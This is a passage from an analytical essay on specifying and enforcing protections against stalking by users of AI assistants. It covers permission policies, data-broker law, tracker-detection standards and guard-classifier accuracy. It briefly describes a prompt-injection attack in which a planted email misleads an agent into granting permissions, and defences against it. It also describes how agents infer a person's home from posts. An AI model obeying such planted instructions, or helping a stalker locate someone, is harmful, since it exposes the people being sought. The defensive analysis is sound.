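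A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in an email that mislead the model into granting new permissions. Progent therefore has a solver compare the policies before and after each change. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy P′ adds no permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker completely misleads the language model.

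Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack agents, from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent while the agent stayed useful. In this test, Progent approved every new permission automatically to simulate a careless user, so the improvement came from the policies that the language model wrote, not from the guarantee.

Shi and colleagues assume that the user is benign and the attacker is an outsider. A man looking for his former girlfriend would approve every permission his assistant requested. To protect her, the AI company could use what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, fixed rules that apply to every task and override the rules for any particular one. If the company writes the policy and the user can't edit it, the policy can forbid address lookups even when he approves them.

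The company would have to spell out what it forbids. Under Shi and colleagues' algorithm, when the generic policy has no rule that applies to a call, the policy for the task decides, and it may allow the call. Only calls that the generic policy explicitly forbids are sure to stay blocked. This contradicts their claim that an agent can never do more than its generic policy allows. A generic list of approved recipients therefore gives no protection unless the company adds a rule against sending to anyone else. That rule is easy to leave out, which supports the criticism in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) that Progent's guarantees depend on error-prone, hand-written policies.

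Progent also checks only tool calls, while an address reaches the user as text. If a model reproduces an address from its training data or infers it, there may be no tool call to block. In one of the audits by Chen and colleagues, a volunteer's posts came from cafés near work in one city during the week and from a second city at weekends. The agent inferred the weekly commute and the location of the family home from this pattern, although no source stated either.

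CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it. An assistant using these labels could send a woman's address to a florist without showing it to the user. But she might not want the flowers, and the florist might send the user a delivery photograph that shows her front door.

### Blocked sources and quotas

The simplest control on lookups is a list of websites that the assistant may not open, starting with people-search services. If all the assistant's web traffic passes through a monitor, an engineer can prove that no request goes to a listed site. But the company has to trust that the list is complete. The old address that ChatGPT gave Novak seems to have come from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he sent to a US government agency in 2016. Nobody compiling a list of data brokers would have included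 that. Archives and mirror sites also keep copies of pages after the original publisher deletes them.

A quota limits how many people a user can look up in a given period. It has the same logical form as a limit on letters, so a monitor can enforce it in the same way. Progent's rules are less suitable because they check the pending call. Kekatos and colleagues note that such systems also check, at most, a flag set earlier in the session.

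Quotas work against bulk searches. A limit of five people a month would stop a user from collecting the home addresses of every nurse at a hospital. It would also stop a lawyer's assistant who has to find 30 witnesses, and it wouldn't protect a woman from a former boyfriend who needs only her address. A limit on repeated searches for the same person would help her more. A man who looks up her address every month may be waiting for her to move again, and few other people have a reason to keep looking.

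### Permissions tied to a purpose

An engineer can also restrict a source to particular purposes. American law does this for credit files. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets a credit bureau supply a report on someone in a list of circumstances "and no other", according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 1681b*. The bureau may respond to a court order or to the person's own written instructions, or supply a report to someone it "has reason to believe" will use it for a listed purpose. PolicyRisk's *§1681b Permissible Purposes of Consumer Reports* summarises these purposes, which include lending, hiring and insurance but not finding a former girlfriend.

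Whether a bureau has reason to believe something is subjective, but other parts of the Act require steps that leave a record. Under the U.S. Code (2023), a company that buys a report to resell it must tell the bureau who the final user is and each purpose the report will be used for, and must make reasonable efforts to verify this before the resale. Obtaining a report under false pretences is a federal crime.

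A personal AI could require the same steps. An engineer can prove that no user receives an address until the user has verified his name and certified a purpose, but cannot prove that the certification is true. A stalker can still lie, but he must do so under his own name, in a record prosecutors can use later. This probably deters people who have something to lose, but it is less likely to stop a man who is already sending threats from his own phone.

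The companies that sell home addresses mostly avoid these duties. American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* reports that data brokers say the FCRA doesn't cover them. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, proposed to treat them as credit bureaus under the Act. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025. According to The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers*, the bureau's acting director said the rule was "not necessary or appropriate at this time". The law firm Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025) notes that the CFPB also cited commenters' concerns about its legal authority. An AI company could still require a purpose for each lookup, but a user it turned away could buy the address from a broker that doesn't ask for a purpose.

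### Suppression lists

California's Delete Act of 2023 created a state platform where residents can send one request asking every registered data broker to delete their data. The platform opened to the public in January 2026, and the Act requires brokers to start processing requests on 1 August 2026 and to check for new ones at least every 45 days. But people-search services rely heavily on public records, such as voter rolls, and the Act generally exempts information from those records.

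New Jersey's Daniel's Law protects a much smaller group more directly. Legislators passed it in 2020 after a gunman went to the home of a federal judge, Esther Salas, and killed her son Daniel. Judges, prosecutors and police officers can give a company ten business days to stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers, and can sue if it doesn't. A nurse whose former boyfriend is looking for her has no such right under the law. Data brokers challenged the law on free-speech grounds, and appealed after a federal judge rejected the challenge in November 2024.

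An assistant can check a suppression list before every answer, and an engineer can easily prove that it does. The company still has to trust that the list is accurate and that nobody steals it. Also, if the assistant finds most people but refuses to look for one woman, the user learns that she has asked for protection. An assistant that refuses to give out any home address without an approved ground avoids this problem. It needs a suppression list only for people whose addresses it should withhold even from users with such a ground.

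### Who controls the list of recipients

An allowlist for outgoing messages restricts an assistant to approved recipients. An engineer can prove that the assistant messages no one else, but how useful this proof is depends on who can add names to the list. If the user can, the list still protects him from a hijacked assistant, but it doesn't protect a woman from his unwanted messages, because he can add her name.

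If only recipients can add themselves, the list does protect her. He could send her a single standard contact request, with no message of his own, and she could accept or decline it. Employers, shops and newspapers could publish addresses that accept messages from anyone, so job applications would still get through. A man who wanted to apologise to an old friend would need her to accept his request first.

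A request to stop contact should cover every channel, or a woman who blocks a man's emails will get text messages instead. Let c and c′ be two contact channels. The rule is

if Send(c′) and SamePerson(c, c′), then not ONCE Stop(c).

The monitor can enforce this for two channels only if its records link both to the same person, so it can't cover a second phone number that isn't recorded as hers.

### Knowing that two accounts belong to one person

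Records of who owns which account can miss a link, which lets the stalker's message through, or contain a false one, which makes the assistant block messages to someone who never asked for that. Names are poor evidence of ownership, since a father and son may share one, and when Novak asked ChatGPT for another of his numbers, it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak. Phone numbers are better evidence, but couples sometimes share a phone, and phone companies reassign old numbers to new customers.

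The assistant also has to recognise the sender. Blocking one account would not have stopped the defendant in *Counterman*, who kept opening new ones. Verifying every user's identity would help, but it would also reduce their privacy.

A complete record of the woman's channels would also be dangerous. To block all of them, she would have to give her new number, her second email address and perhaps her pseudonym to the company that runs her former boyfriend's assistant. If he got hold of that record, he would have the contact details he was looking for. A standard hash function, which turns each number into a fixed code, gives little protection. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a thief with an ordinary computer could hash all of them and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this unless the thief steals the key too.

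The block can expose her even if nobody steals anything. Suppose the man has narrowed her pseudonymous account down to 20 candidates and asks his assistant to message each one. It sends 19 messages and refuses to send one, so he learns which account is hers. The assistant could hide this by claiming to have sent all 20, but then it would be lying to its user.

Enforcing the block at her end is probably better. Her phone and mail provider would keep the list of blocked senders and silently discard his messages, so his assistant could truthfully report that it had sent them. No AI company would then need a record of her accounts. For this to work, every message from an assistant would have to carry a code that identifies the user, though not necessarily by name, and stays the same when he opens a new account. An engineer can prove that the assistant attaches the code to every message, but must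 trust the company to give each person only one. The proof doesn't cover messages that the man sends without the assistant.

### People with good reasons to search

A ban on giving out home addresses would also affect people who need them for legitimate reasons. The table lists four such people, the approved ground each could cite, and what might replace the address.

| Person searching | Evidence they could offer | Possible substitute |
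|---|---|---|
| Process server, who delivers court papers | A case number that the court can confirm | Often none, because many papers must be delivered in person |
| Reporter | A letter from an editor, if there is one | A workplace, a lawyer or a forwarded message |
| Someone looking for a lost relative | Birth or adoption records | A forwarded message |
| Stalking victim who wants to know whether he has moved nearby | A court order, if she has one | A warning if he lives within a certain distance |

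The process server has the best evidence, and an assistant could check it automatically. But a stalker can get the same evidence by suing the woman. The assistant could reduce this risk by releasing the address only to a licensed process server, never to the person who sued.

Reporters are harder to accommodate. Many countries do not require reporters to have a licence, so an assistant that required credentials would favour large newspapers over freelancers and local bloggers. Forwarding a reporter's message would also alert the subject of an investigation, who may then avoid the reporter.

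Forwarding messages works fairly well for contacting lost relatives. But a man who writes to the sister he last saw in childhood and gets no answer may never find out whether the message reached her. That is a real loss for him, though she may have left the family because of someone in it.

A victim can often get what she needs without her stalker's address. If she wants to know whether he has moved nearby, the assistant could tell her only whether he lives within ten miles. This is safe only if she can't repeat the question from different places. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possible locations, so a user who could choose where to measure from might find one street among 500 in nine questions (2⁹ = 512). The assistant should therefore measure only from the user's verified home and limit how often it answers. A stalker who pretended to be a victim would then learn whether the woman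 he is stalking lives within ten miles of his home, which is much less than her address but still more than he should know.

Many commercial searches don't need a home address. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which compares AI services for finding people, uses only publicly available professional information in its tests. Limiting an assistant to such information would satisfy most recruiters, but it would not be enough to protect the nurse, because her workplace is professional information too.

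### Whether the user can search elsewhere

The main objection to all these controls is that the user can find the address without an assistant, which is often true in the United States. Sherman notes that people-search services, which anyone can find with a search engine, sell addresses for a few dollars or less and rarely make any serious check on the buyer. If a woman's address is on the first page of results, the assistant's refusal might delay a man looking for her by a minute.

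But ease of access matters even when information is public. Sherman points out that before data brokers put public records online, a man who wanted to find a woman's address in them had to know roughly where she lived, visit a government office and wait for the record. Now he needs little more than her name. Assistants make the search even easier. Harrison Dupré describes people-search sites as crowded and hard to read, and Grok as very good at matching their records with social media and workplace pages. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent using GPT-4o took about five minutes per person, compared with about 18 for human experts, and found several times as many facts.

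An assistant's refusal protects a person more when her information is hard to find elsewhere. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers ask websites to erase their information, and the sites removed both the original pages and later copies. A woman who has done this, and whom data brokers no longer list, is much harder to find by hand. The man's best remaining way to find her may be to have an assistant work out where she lives from café photographs. A proof that the assistant never looks up an address would not prevent this.

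## Covert tracking: a harm that can be partly specified

A man may track a woman by hiding a location tag in her bag. These tags are about the size of a coin, usually cost less than $30, and help people find lost keys and luggage. Tile, Apple and Samsung had sold more than 100 million of them by 2024, according to *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking* (Eldridge, Beck and colleagues, 2024). By then, stalkers and other criminals had used tags in hundreds of incidents, some of which ended in assault or murder. Engineers have come closer to formally specifying this harm than they have with harassing messages or doxxing.

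### How a finding network locates a tag

A tag has no GPS receiver and no internet connection. It sends short Bluetooth messages and relies on other people's phones to report where it is. Kumar, Ortega Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 49 papers and specifications, describe the simplest version:

1. During setup, the tag and its owner's phone agree on a shared secret.
2. When the tag is away from that phone, it broadcasts an encryption key that it derives from the secret.
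3. A stranger's phone hears the broadcast, encrypts its own GPS position with that key, and uploads the result.
4. The owner's phone works out which keys the tag has used, downloads the matching reports and decrypts them.

The stranger whose phone reports a tag's position notices nothing, and in Apple's and Google's networks the company can't read the position. *Who Can Find My Devices?* (Heinrich, Stute and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's network as the first of its kind to commit to strong privacy goals. The goals are to keep the reporting phones anonymous, prevent outsiders from tracking the owner, and keep the reports confidential. None of them protects a woman from being tracked by a tag that someone else has put in her bag.

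In tests of Apple's and Samsung's tags, Ibrahim, Varvello and colleagues (2023), in *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!*, could locate a tag to within 100 metres in about ten minutes 55 per cent of the time. They conclude that tags are impractical for following someone to a precise place in real time. That is less reassuring for a woman who has moved to get away from someone, because her bag is at home every night and the network has hours to report it. The networks have also grown since then. Google launched one in April 2024 that can use billions of Android phones, as Böttger, Matern and colleagues (2025) note in *Okay Google, Where's My Tracker?*

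### Rotating identifiers and the target property

If a tag always broadcast the same identifier, anyone with a few Bluetooth receivers could follow its owner around town, so tags change their identifiers. A tag that does so every 15 minutes uses 96 a day, and a listener can't tell it from 96 different tags. The woman's phone can't either, so if the tag in her bag kept changing its identifier, its signals would look like those of a series of strangers' tags going past.

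Eldridge and colleagues point out that a stalker's target and an eavesdropper trying to follow a tag's owner have nearly the same problem, because both need to work out that a series of broadcasts came from one tag. The case resembles that of the stalker and the victim who send an assistant identical requests, except that here a machine can measure a difference in how long the tag stays within range. A tag in the woman's bag stays with her for hours, while a receiver in a shop doorway hears a passing owner's tag for a few minutes.

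The property that engineers want is that a tag is revealed to any person it travels with for long enough, unless that person is its owner. In the notation of the earlier rules, for every tag g and person p,

if TravelsWith(g, p) has been true for T minutes and not Owner(p, g), then Warned(p, g).

This rule doesn't mention the owner's purpose, the target's fear or what a reasonable person would think. It also requires a warning instead of a block, which leaves the woman to decide whether the tracking is unwanted. She knows whether she borrowed her sister's keys this morning. A false alarm usually takes her only a minute to deal with, so the phone can warn her on fairly weak evidence.

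### The Apple and Google specification

At first, a target's protection depended on which phone she had. In 2022 iPhones could warn their users about an unknown AirTag, but Android had no comparable built-in protection, so researchers released an Android app called *AirGuard* (2022). Apple and Google have since written a joint specification for tag makers. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, June 2026) is the current version. It is mandatory only for trackers that are hard to spot, and is merely recommended for those longer than 30 cm, larger than 18 by 13 cm, or over 250 cubic centimetres.

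| Situation | What the tag must do |
|---|---|
| It is near its owner's phone | Change its identifier every 15 minutes |
| It has been away from that phone for more than 30 minutes | Switch to "separated" mode, and then keep each identifier for 24 hours |
| Its owner can see its location, or could in the past 24 hours, and it is in separated mode | Broadcast at least every 4 seconds in a format that all phones recognise |
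| It has been in separated mode for a random period of 8 to 24 hours | Make a sound when it moves, if it has a motion detector |
| Someone nearby asks it to make a sound while it is in separated mode | Play one for 5 to 30 seconds |

The 24-hour identifier lets a phone recognise that it has detected the same tag in several places. The sound can alert people without a phone that can warn them. An engineer could check the tag's software against most of these timing rules, much as a monitor checks a limit on letters.

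The specification is less exact about T, the time before a phone warns its user. It defines detection as noticing an unknown tracker that travels with a person "over time". In the simplest version that Kumar and colleagues describe, a phone counts the places where it has detected the same identifier and warns its user when the count passes a threshold. They report that the companies don't publish their rules, which may also depend on things like the time of day or the phone's battery level. Eldridge and colleagues estimate that Apple's rule takes 15 to 60 minutes to trigger a warning. Distance is also inexact, because "near the owner" depends on whether the tag and the owner's phone can reach each other by Bluetooth, which walls affect.

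After a warning, the woman can make the tag play a sound, read its identifier, and see either the last four digits of its owner's phone number or a partly hidden email address. This is a sensible compromise, because four digits tell a stranger who finds a lost suitcase very little, but the woman may recognise them as the end of her former boyfriend's number. The network also has to record the owner's contact details, and should give them to the police in response to a valid legal request.

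The document is still a draft, and efforts to turn it into a standard have been slow. In February 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, was consulting on a working group for this purpose (IETF, *WG Review*, 2024). Under its charter, the Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (DULT) group is to produce a common protocol that includes a baseline algorithm for deciding when tracking is unwanted (IETF, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*). The group was supposed to submit the protocol by July 2025, but the charter page still listed that milestone in June 2026.

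In April 2026 the only active draft on the IETF's list of the group's documents was a threat analysis. Two others had expired. One of them, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers Accessory Protocol* (Ledvina, Lazarov and colleagues, 2024), is the direct successor to the Apple and Google text and was last revised in November 2024. The threat analysis, *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), is further along and was updated in August, but it defers detection algorithms to a separate document. So although phones already warn people about trackers, there is no agreed public value for T that an outsider could use to check whether the warnings come in time.

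### Recovering a tag's identity from enough broadcasts

Keeping one identifier for 24 hours helps targets but puts honest owners at risk, because anyone who carries a tag away from its paired phone becomes easy to follow for a day. Eldridge and colleagues say this happens often, partly because people share keys and cars but can't easily pair an AirTag with several phones. They designed a tag that changes its identifier every few seconds but becomes recognisable to someone who stays near it long enough.

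The design relies on *secret sharing*, which splits a secret into pieces so that only someone with enough of them can recover it. If the secret is 7, a designer could choose the line y = 7 + 3x and hand out points on it, such as (2, 13) and (5, 22). Someone with only the first point learns nothing about the secret, because any possible secret fits some line through that point. With both points, they can calculate the slope, (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and follow the line back to x = 0, where y is 13 − 2·3 = 7. Curves of higher degree need more points, so the designer can choose how many pieces it takes to recover the secret.

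Here the secret is the tag's identity. Every four seconds the tag switches to a new identifier and broadcasts a new point on the curve. Nearby phones store these points and don't pass them on to the company. A phone that stays with the tag for an hour can hear up to 900 points. If it hears at least 825, it can recover the identity and contact the tag to find out where it is. A listener who hears 591 or fewer can't even tell that any two of them came from the same tag. Since 591 points take about 39 minutes to broadcast, an honest owner can be near a hostile receiver for that long in a day without becoming traceable. (The tag starts a new secret every 24 hours.)

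Ordinary secret sharing would fail at this because it numbers the points. If two broadcasts carried different values for point number 12, a listener would know that they came from different tags. Eldridge and colleagues therefore choose the x-coordinates at random. This makes recovery harder, because a phone in a railway station receives a mixture of unlabelled points from many tags. It may have to find a curve through 825 points out of 3,150 without knowing which belong together. To solve this, the researchers treat the other tags' points as errors in a garbled message and apply the mathematics of error-correcting codes.

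### What is proved, and the cost of privacy

Let w be the number of points a phone hears, s the number it needs from one tag, and t the largest number that reveals nothing. Eldridge and colleagues have one version in which they can prove both the owner's privacy and the phone's ability to recover the identity, but it works only if

s > √(w·t).

With s = 825 and w = 3,150, t can be at most 216, which would give the owner only about 14 minutes of privacy.

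Their practical version splits the identity across c curves and broadcasts a point on each of them at the same x-coordinate. A phone can then recover the identity as long as the share of points from other tags is no more than about

c/(c + 1) · (1 − t/w).

With c = 10 and t = 591, this limit is 73.9 per cent. Other tags supply 2,325 of the 3,150 points, or 73.8 per cent, so the owner's 39 minutes are about the most this method can provide with these numbers.

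For this version, Eldridge and colleagues prove that a listener with too few points can't link them. They don't prove that a phone with enough points always recovers the identity, but they tested the method and chose settings meant to make it succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, even when the phone misses some broadcasts. The proof therefore protects the honest owner, but the woman with a tag in her bag has to rely on experimental results. Those results are good evidence, and her phone can try again every few minutes, but calling the system "provably" safe for targets overstates them.

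| Design | How often the identifier changes away from the owner | How long a listener can hear the tag without being able to trace it | How long before a phone can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google specification | 24 hours | No protection | 15–60 minutes (estimate for Apple) |
| Secret sharing, 4-second changes | 4 seconds | 39 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Secret sharing, 1-minute changes | 1 minute | 41 minutes | 60 minutes |
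| Secret sharing, 4-second changes and larger Bluetooth messages | 4 seconds | 46 minutes | 60 minutes |

A designer can't improve both times at once without sending more data. The formula depends only on ratios, so halving the detection time from an hour to 30 minutes would also roughly halve the owner's 39 minutes. Many people get home from work in less than an hour, so a tag can reveal where a target lives before she is warned. A warning at that point can't make her address secret again, but it still lets her remove the tag and prepare for a visit.

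The proof also relies on a world model, which assumes that tags follow the protocol and that an eavesdropper doesn't have receivers everywhere the owner goes. An eavesdropper who did would receive as much as a target's phone does, and the design is possible only because an eavesdropper receives less.

According to Kumar and colleagues, a tag using this design would also have to broadcast twice as often as Apple's, halving its battery life. Manufacturers usually aim for about a year on a coin cell, so owners would have to change the battery about every six months. Delano and colleagues think the design could protect owners without making detection worse, but they call for more research on how well it works with many tags at once.

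### What the property leaves out

The property uses ownership and proximity as proxies for whether tracking is welcome. These proxies work well when a stranger or a former partner has planted the tag, but they are much less reliable within a household.

Suppose a father puts a tag on the family's car keys and his daughter borrows the car every Saturday. Her phone keeps warning her about the tag because she isn't its registered owner. Delano and colleagues worry that people who get repeated false alarms will ignore every alert. They suggest letting users silence alerts about a relative's tag, or giving a lower score to a tag that follows a predictable pattern of shared use. This would help the daughter. But a controlling husband is also a relative, and his tag on the car his wife drives to work may follow an equally predictable pattern.

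In one composite case based on reports from the field, a jealous partner always seems to know which friend the other has visited. The couple live together, so the tracking tag is usually near its owner, and tags don't trigger warnings then. The partner who eventually receives a warning thinks the tag is in the car but can't find it, and can't take the car to a mechanic because the jealous partner controls the money and would notice. Now Warned(p, g) is true and the system has met its specification, but the tracking continues.

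Warned(p, g) also assumes that a warning on her phone reaches her and nobody else. In another case, the victim's partner works in technology and insists on checking the victim's phone for "dangerous apps". An adviser at a domestic violence programme mentions an app that scans for tags, but the victim doesn't dare install it because the partner would see it. Even an automatic alert could be dangerous on that phone. Delano and colleagues suggest letting people use another device to read a log of alerts. They also warn that an abuser who is often nearby may become more controlling when a victim takes visible security measures.

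Other victims have formally agreed to the tracking. A woman may share her location with her husband because he gets angry when she refuses. The phone records her consent the same way it would if she wanted him to know when to start dinner. If the man in the running example asks his assistant to tell him when a woman is at home, a rule that requires her to have shared her calendar will let the assistant answer, even if she shared it under this kind of pressure. Delano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Diana Freed and others in which 72 per cent of survivors said an abuser had forced or pressured them to share passwords. In the same study, 41 per cent said an abuser they lived with had gone through their device when they weren't looking, and 67 per cent said an abuser had got into their accounts remotely.

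An engineer can make consent somewhat better evidence that someone is sharing her location willingly. A woman's phone could ask her every month, preferably when she is alone, whether she still wants to share her location with her husband. It could also let her share only her city. But her husband will see the change if she stops sharing or shares a less precise location, and he may demand an explanation, so no phone setting can make it safe for her to refuse him.

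Many abusers don't need a tag, because the target already carries a phone. In 2018 Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues searched app stores and the web for software that people could use to spy on a partner. They found dozens of openly sold spyware tools, but most of the several hundred apps they identified were *dual-use*, meaning that they had a legitimate purpose, such as finding a stolen phone or keeping a child safe, but could also be used to follow an adult. The antivirus and anti-spyware programs they tested failed to flag dual-use apps as a threat. This is understandable, because a mother checking on her ten-year-old and a man tracking his girlfriend can use the same app with the same settings.

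Freed and colleagues found that many abusers had no special technical skill and used a phone or an account through its ordinary screens, as its owner would. Spying through phones is still a concern, and several of the questions from abuse victims that Prakash and colleagues put to chatbots in their 2026 study were about spyware. But Delano and colleagues exclude monitoring apps, connected cars and cloud accounts from their threat model because one analysis can't cover every technology that reports a location.

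Part of the property would also apply to apps. An operating system can log which apps read a phone's location in the background, and it could be required to show the phone's user a list of them every week. This would expose an app that someone installed secretly. The list wouldn't help a woman whose husband logs in to her own account with a password he made her give him, because his login would look the same as hers.

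### Why tracking went further than speech

Engineers could formalise some of this because a tracking tag has to transmit to be useful, which gives nearby phones a signal to detect whatever the owner intends. A threatening letter has no comparable signal, since the threat lies in what the words mean to the recipient. The time a tag spends with someone is also measurable, and it separates most planted tags from those that merely pass by. Counting letters is a much less reliable way to distinguish a stalker from an affectionate relative.

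The target's own phone matters just as much. It can alert her to a tag while she can still do something about it, and she can then answer the hardest question herself, which is whether the tracking is unwanted. The monitors for letters and address searches run on the user's assistant, which has to guess what she wants or rely on what he says. A tag alert doesn't require his cooperation or any knowledge of who he is. These alerts were also relatively easy to deploy, because a few companies make both the tags and the software on most of the world's phones.

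The man's personal AI could track the same woman without a device for her phone to detect, by working out when she is at home from her running club's results, her friends' photographs and the times she posts. An engineer could still require the assistant to notify a person if it reports their movements on more than, say, three days in a month. The assistant could count the days from its log, but it would need a way to reach her, and it would have to recognise that a remark such as "her lights are usually on by seven" is a report of her movements.

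## Learned classifiers: labels, errors and base rates

To recognise that "her lights are usually on by seven" reveals a woman's movements, an assistant needs a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples to sort text into categories. It needs another to recognise a threat, or to work out whether "I need some space this month" means stop. Each classifier supplies a learned predicate. For example, Threat(m) could be true of a message m whenever the classifier scores m at 0.5 or higher. A computer can evaluate this as easily as PasswordOK, but what the predicate means depends on who labelled the examples and who chose 0.5.

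### From a written policy to a score

Developers start with a written policy. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chip maker NVIDIA built for training classifiers. The dataset's threat category covers intimidation and "a communication of intent to inflict harm or loss on another person", which is fairly close to what a lawyer would mean by a threat. Its harassment category is much broader than the legal definitions, covering anything that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", including rude or insulting comments. A single rude remark therefore counts as harassment, but a stalker's polite weekly letter counts only if the annotator can tell that it torments somebody.

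Other policies are shorter but no clearer. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), OpenAI's moderation service defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". Like the British Act, this definition uses the word it is supposed to define.

People then apply the policy to examples. For Aegis 2.0, at least three of twelve annotators labelled each conversation between a user and a chatbot, and the majority decided whether it was unsafe. They could also choose "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to decide, as with the message "Off-course you want to hurt me!" This was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled samples, or 13 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues counted all of these as safe when they trained their classifier, but they note that developers who want a more defensive one could count them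 as unsafe.

During training, software adjusts a language model until its answers mostly match the labels. The written definitions may matter little at this stage. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of their classifier with a full description of every category and another with only the category names. The two versions scored almost the same on average at telling safe text from unsafe (0.812 and 0.813). The researchers suspect that the underlying model already contained enough information about each topic. If so, a policy team could spend weeks refining its definition of harassment with little effect on the classifier, unless the annotators also change how they label.

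The trained model usually produces a score. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small classifier of this type that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model assigns a number to each answer, z_yes and z_no, and the score is

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 1, s is 0.73, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. To estimate the chance that the message promotes violence, someone would have to check how often the classifier is right on many messages with similar scores, because a score of 0.73 doesn't by itself mean that the chance is 73 per cent.

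### Fixed categories and policies read at run time

A *guard model* is a classifier that checks what people send to an AI system or what the system sends back. The guard model trained on Aegis 2.0 learned a fixed list of categories. Classifiers like this are fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy usually means retraining them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

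OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead reads a policy together with each message, reasons about how the policy applies, and then gives a label. This is attractive for a concept with open texture, because developers can quickly extend the policy to new cases. If a man trained a chatbot on his former girlfriend's messages, a developer could add a sentence covering such cases the same day. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for developers with few labelled examples, and for uses where speed is less important. Harassment is a nuanced subject, but speed matters for a monitor that has to clear every outgoing message.

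OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies at once. The 120b model labelled 46.3 per cent of the texts correctly, compared with 43.2 per cent for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because one mistake on any policy makes the whole answer wrong. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time.

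OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat a model given only the policy. A developer can collect that many examples of insults from public websites, but examples of stalking would be private letters and texts that the victims would have to hand over.

A policy that developers can edit is useful only if the edits change the right decisions. Chance and Chang tested this with 300 social media posts containing reclaimed slurs, which some members of the insulted groups use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five annotators from the relevant community had labelled each post. The researchers then added guidance on reclaimed language to the models' instructions.

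Adding the new definitions lowered the average violation score from Google's ShieldGemma by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model wrongly flagged fewer friendly posts but became more likely to miss real insults. Two other models, Llama 3 and WildChat, got worse at identifying reclaimed use. The models that produced explanations used words from the new definitions whether they labelled a post reclaimed or derogatory, so a fluent explanation was poor evidence that the model had applied the policy. Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow a policy better.

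### Accuracy on harassment

The most detailed recent figures come from *Shieldstral*, which compares ten guard models on 52 narrow categories. It reports F1 scores, which combine *precision*, the share of flagged messages that belong to the category, and *recall*, the share of messages in the category that the classifier flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of eight of the models on four categories that matter to someone being harassed.

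| Model | Built to read a changeable policy | Bullying | Personal attacks | Violent threats | Doxxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | No | 52.4 | 1.0 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| WildGuard | No | 53.8 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | No | 79.4 | 67.9 | 79.2 | 40.5 |
| Nemotron-Safety 8B | No | 98.2 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 57.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Yes | 92.2 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 80.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 74.7 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 93.4 |
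| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | Yes | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| Shieldstral | Yes | 90.3 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 87.5 |

Shieldstral's developers ran the comparison themselves, but the test data is a bigger concern than favouritism, since a competitor, Nemotron 3.5, beat their model in all four columns. A language model wrote the examples by rewriting harmless texts, and a second model checked them. About half of the examples for each category belong to it, and the rest belong to a closely related one. In a bullying test, for instance, the classifier has to tell bullying from personal attacks. A program that flagged every example would have a precision of about 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, giving an F1 of about 67, which is higher than several of the older models scored.

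The benchmark therefore shows that recent models can distinguish one kind of nasty text from another, but not how often they would flag an ordinary family letter. None of its 52 categories is stalking or repeated unwanted contact.

Other tests are even less specific about harassment. *FlexGuard* (2026) introduces a benchmark that puts harassment in one category with hate and discrimination, so a model could do well on that category by recognising racial slurs. Ghosh and colleagues report that their classifier named the right category about 92 per cent of the time on a dataset from OpenAI. However, they also accepted "Profanity" as the answer for messages labelled as harassment, although people can swear without harassing anyone.

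Small samples add uncertainty. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests guard models on 100 harmful exchanges in each category. When a model catches 85 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its real detection rate runs from 77 to 91 per cent. In the same tests, OpenAI's moderation service caught 95 per cent of the examples in its best category and 38 per cent in its worst, so an overall average is a poor guide to how well a model detects any one harm.

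Bigger models don't always help. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares five classifiers with up to 8 billion parameters. All five had an F1 between 0.29 and 0.43 in three of the seven categories, which the paper attributes to its category definitions. Similarly, *Bielik Guard* (2026) presents two Polish classifiers that scored above 0.87 on self-harm and sexual content but only 0.63 and 0.67 on hate, probably because people disagree about what counts as hate.

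### Whose judgement the labels record

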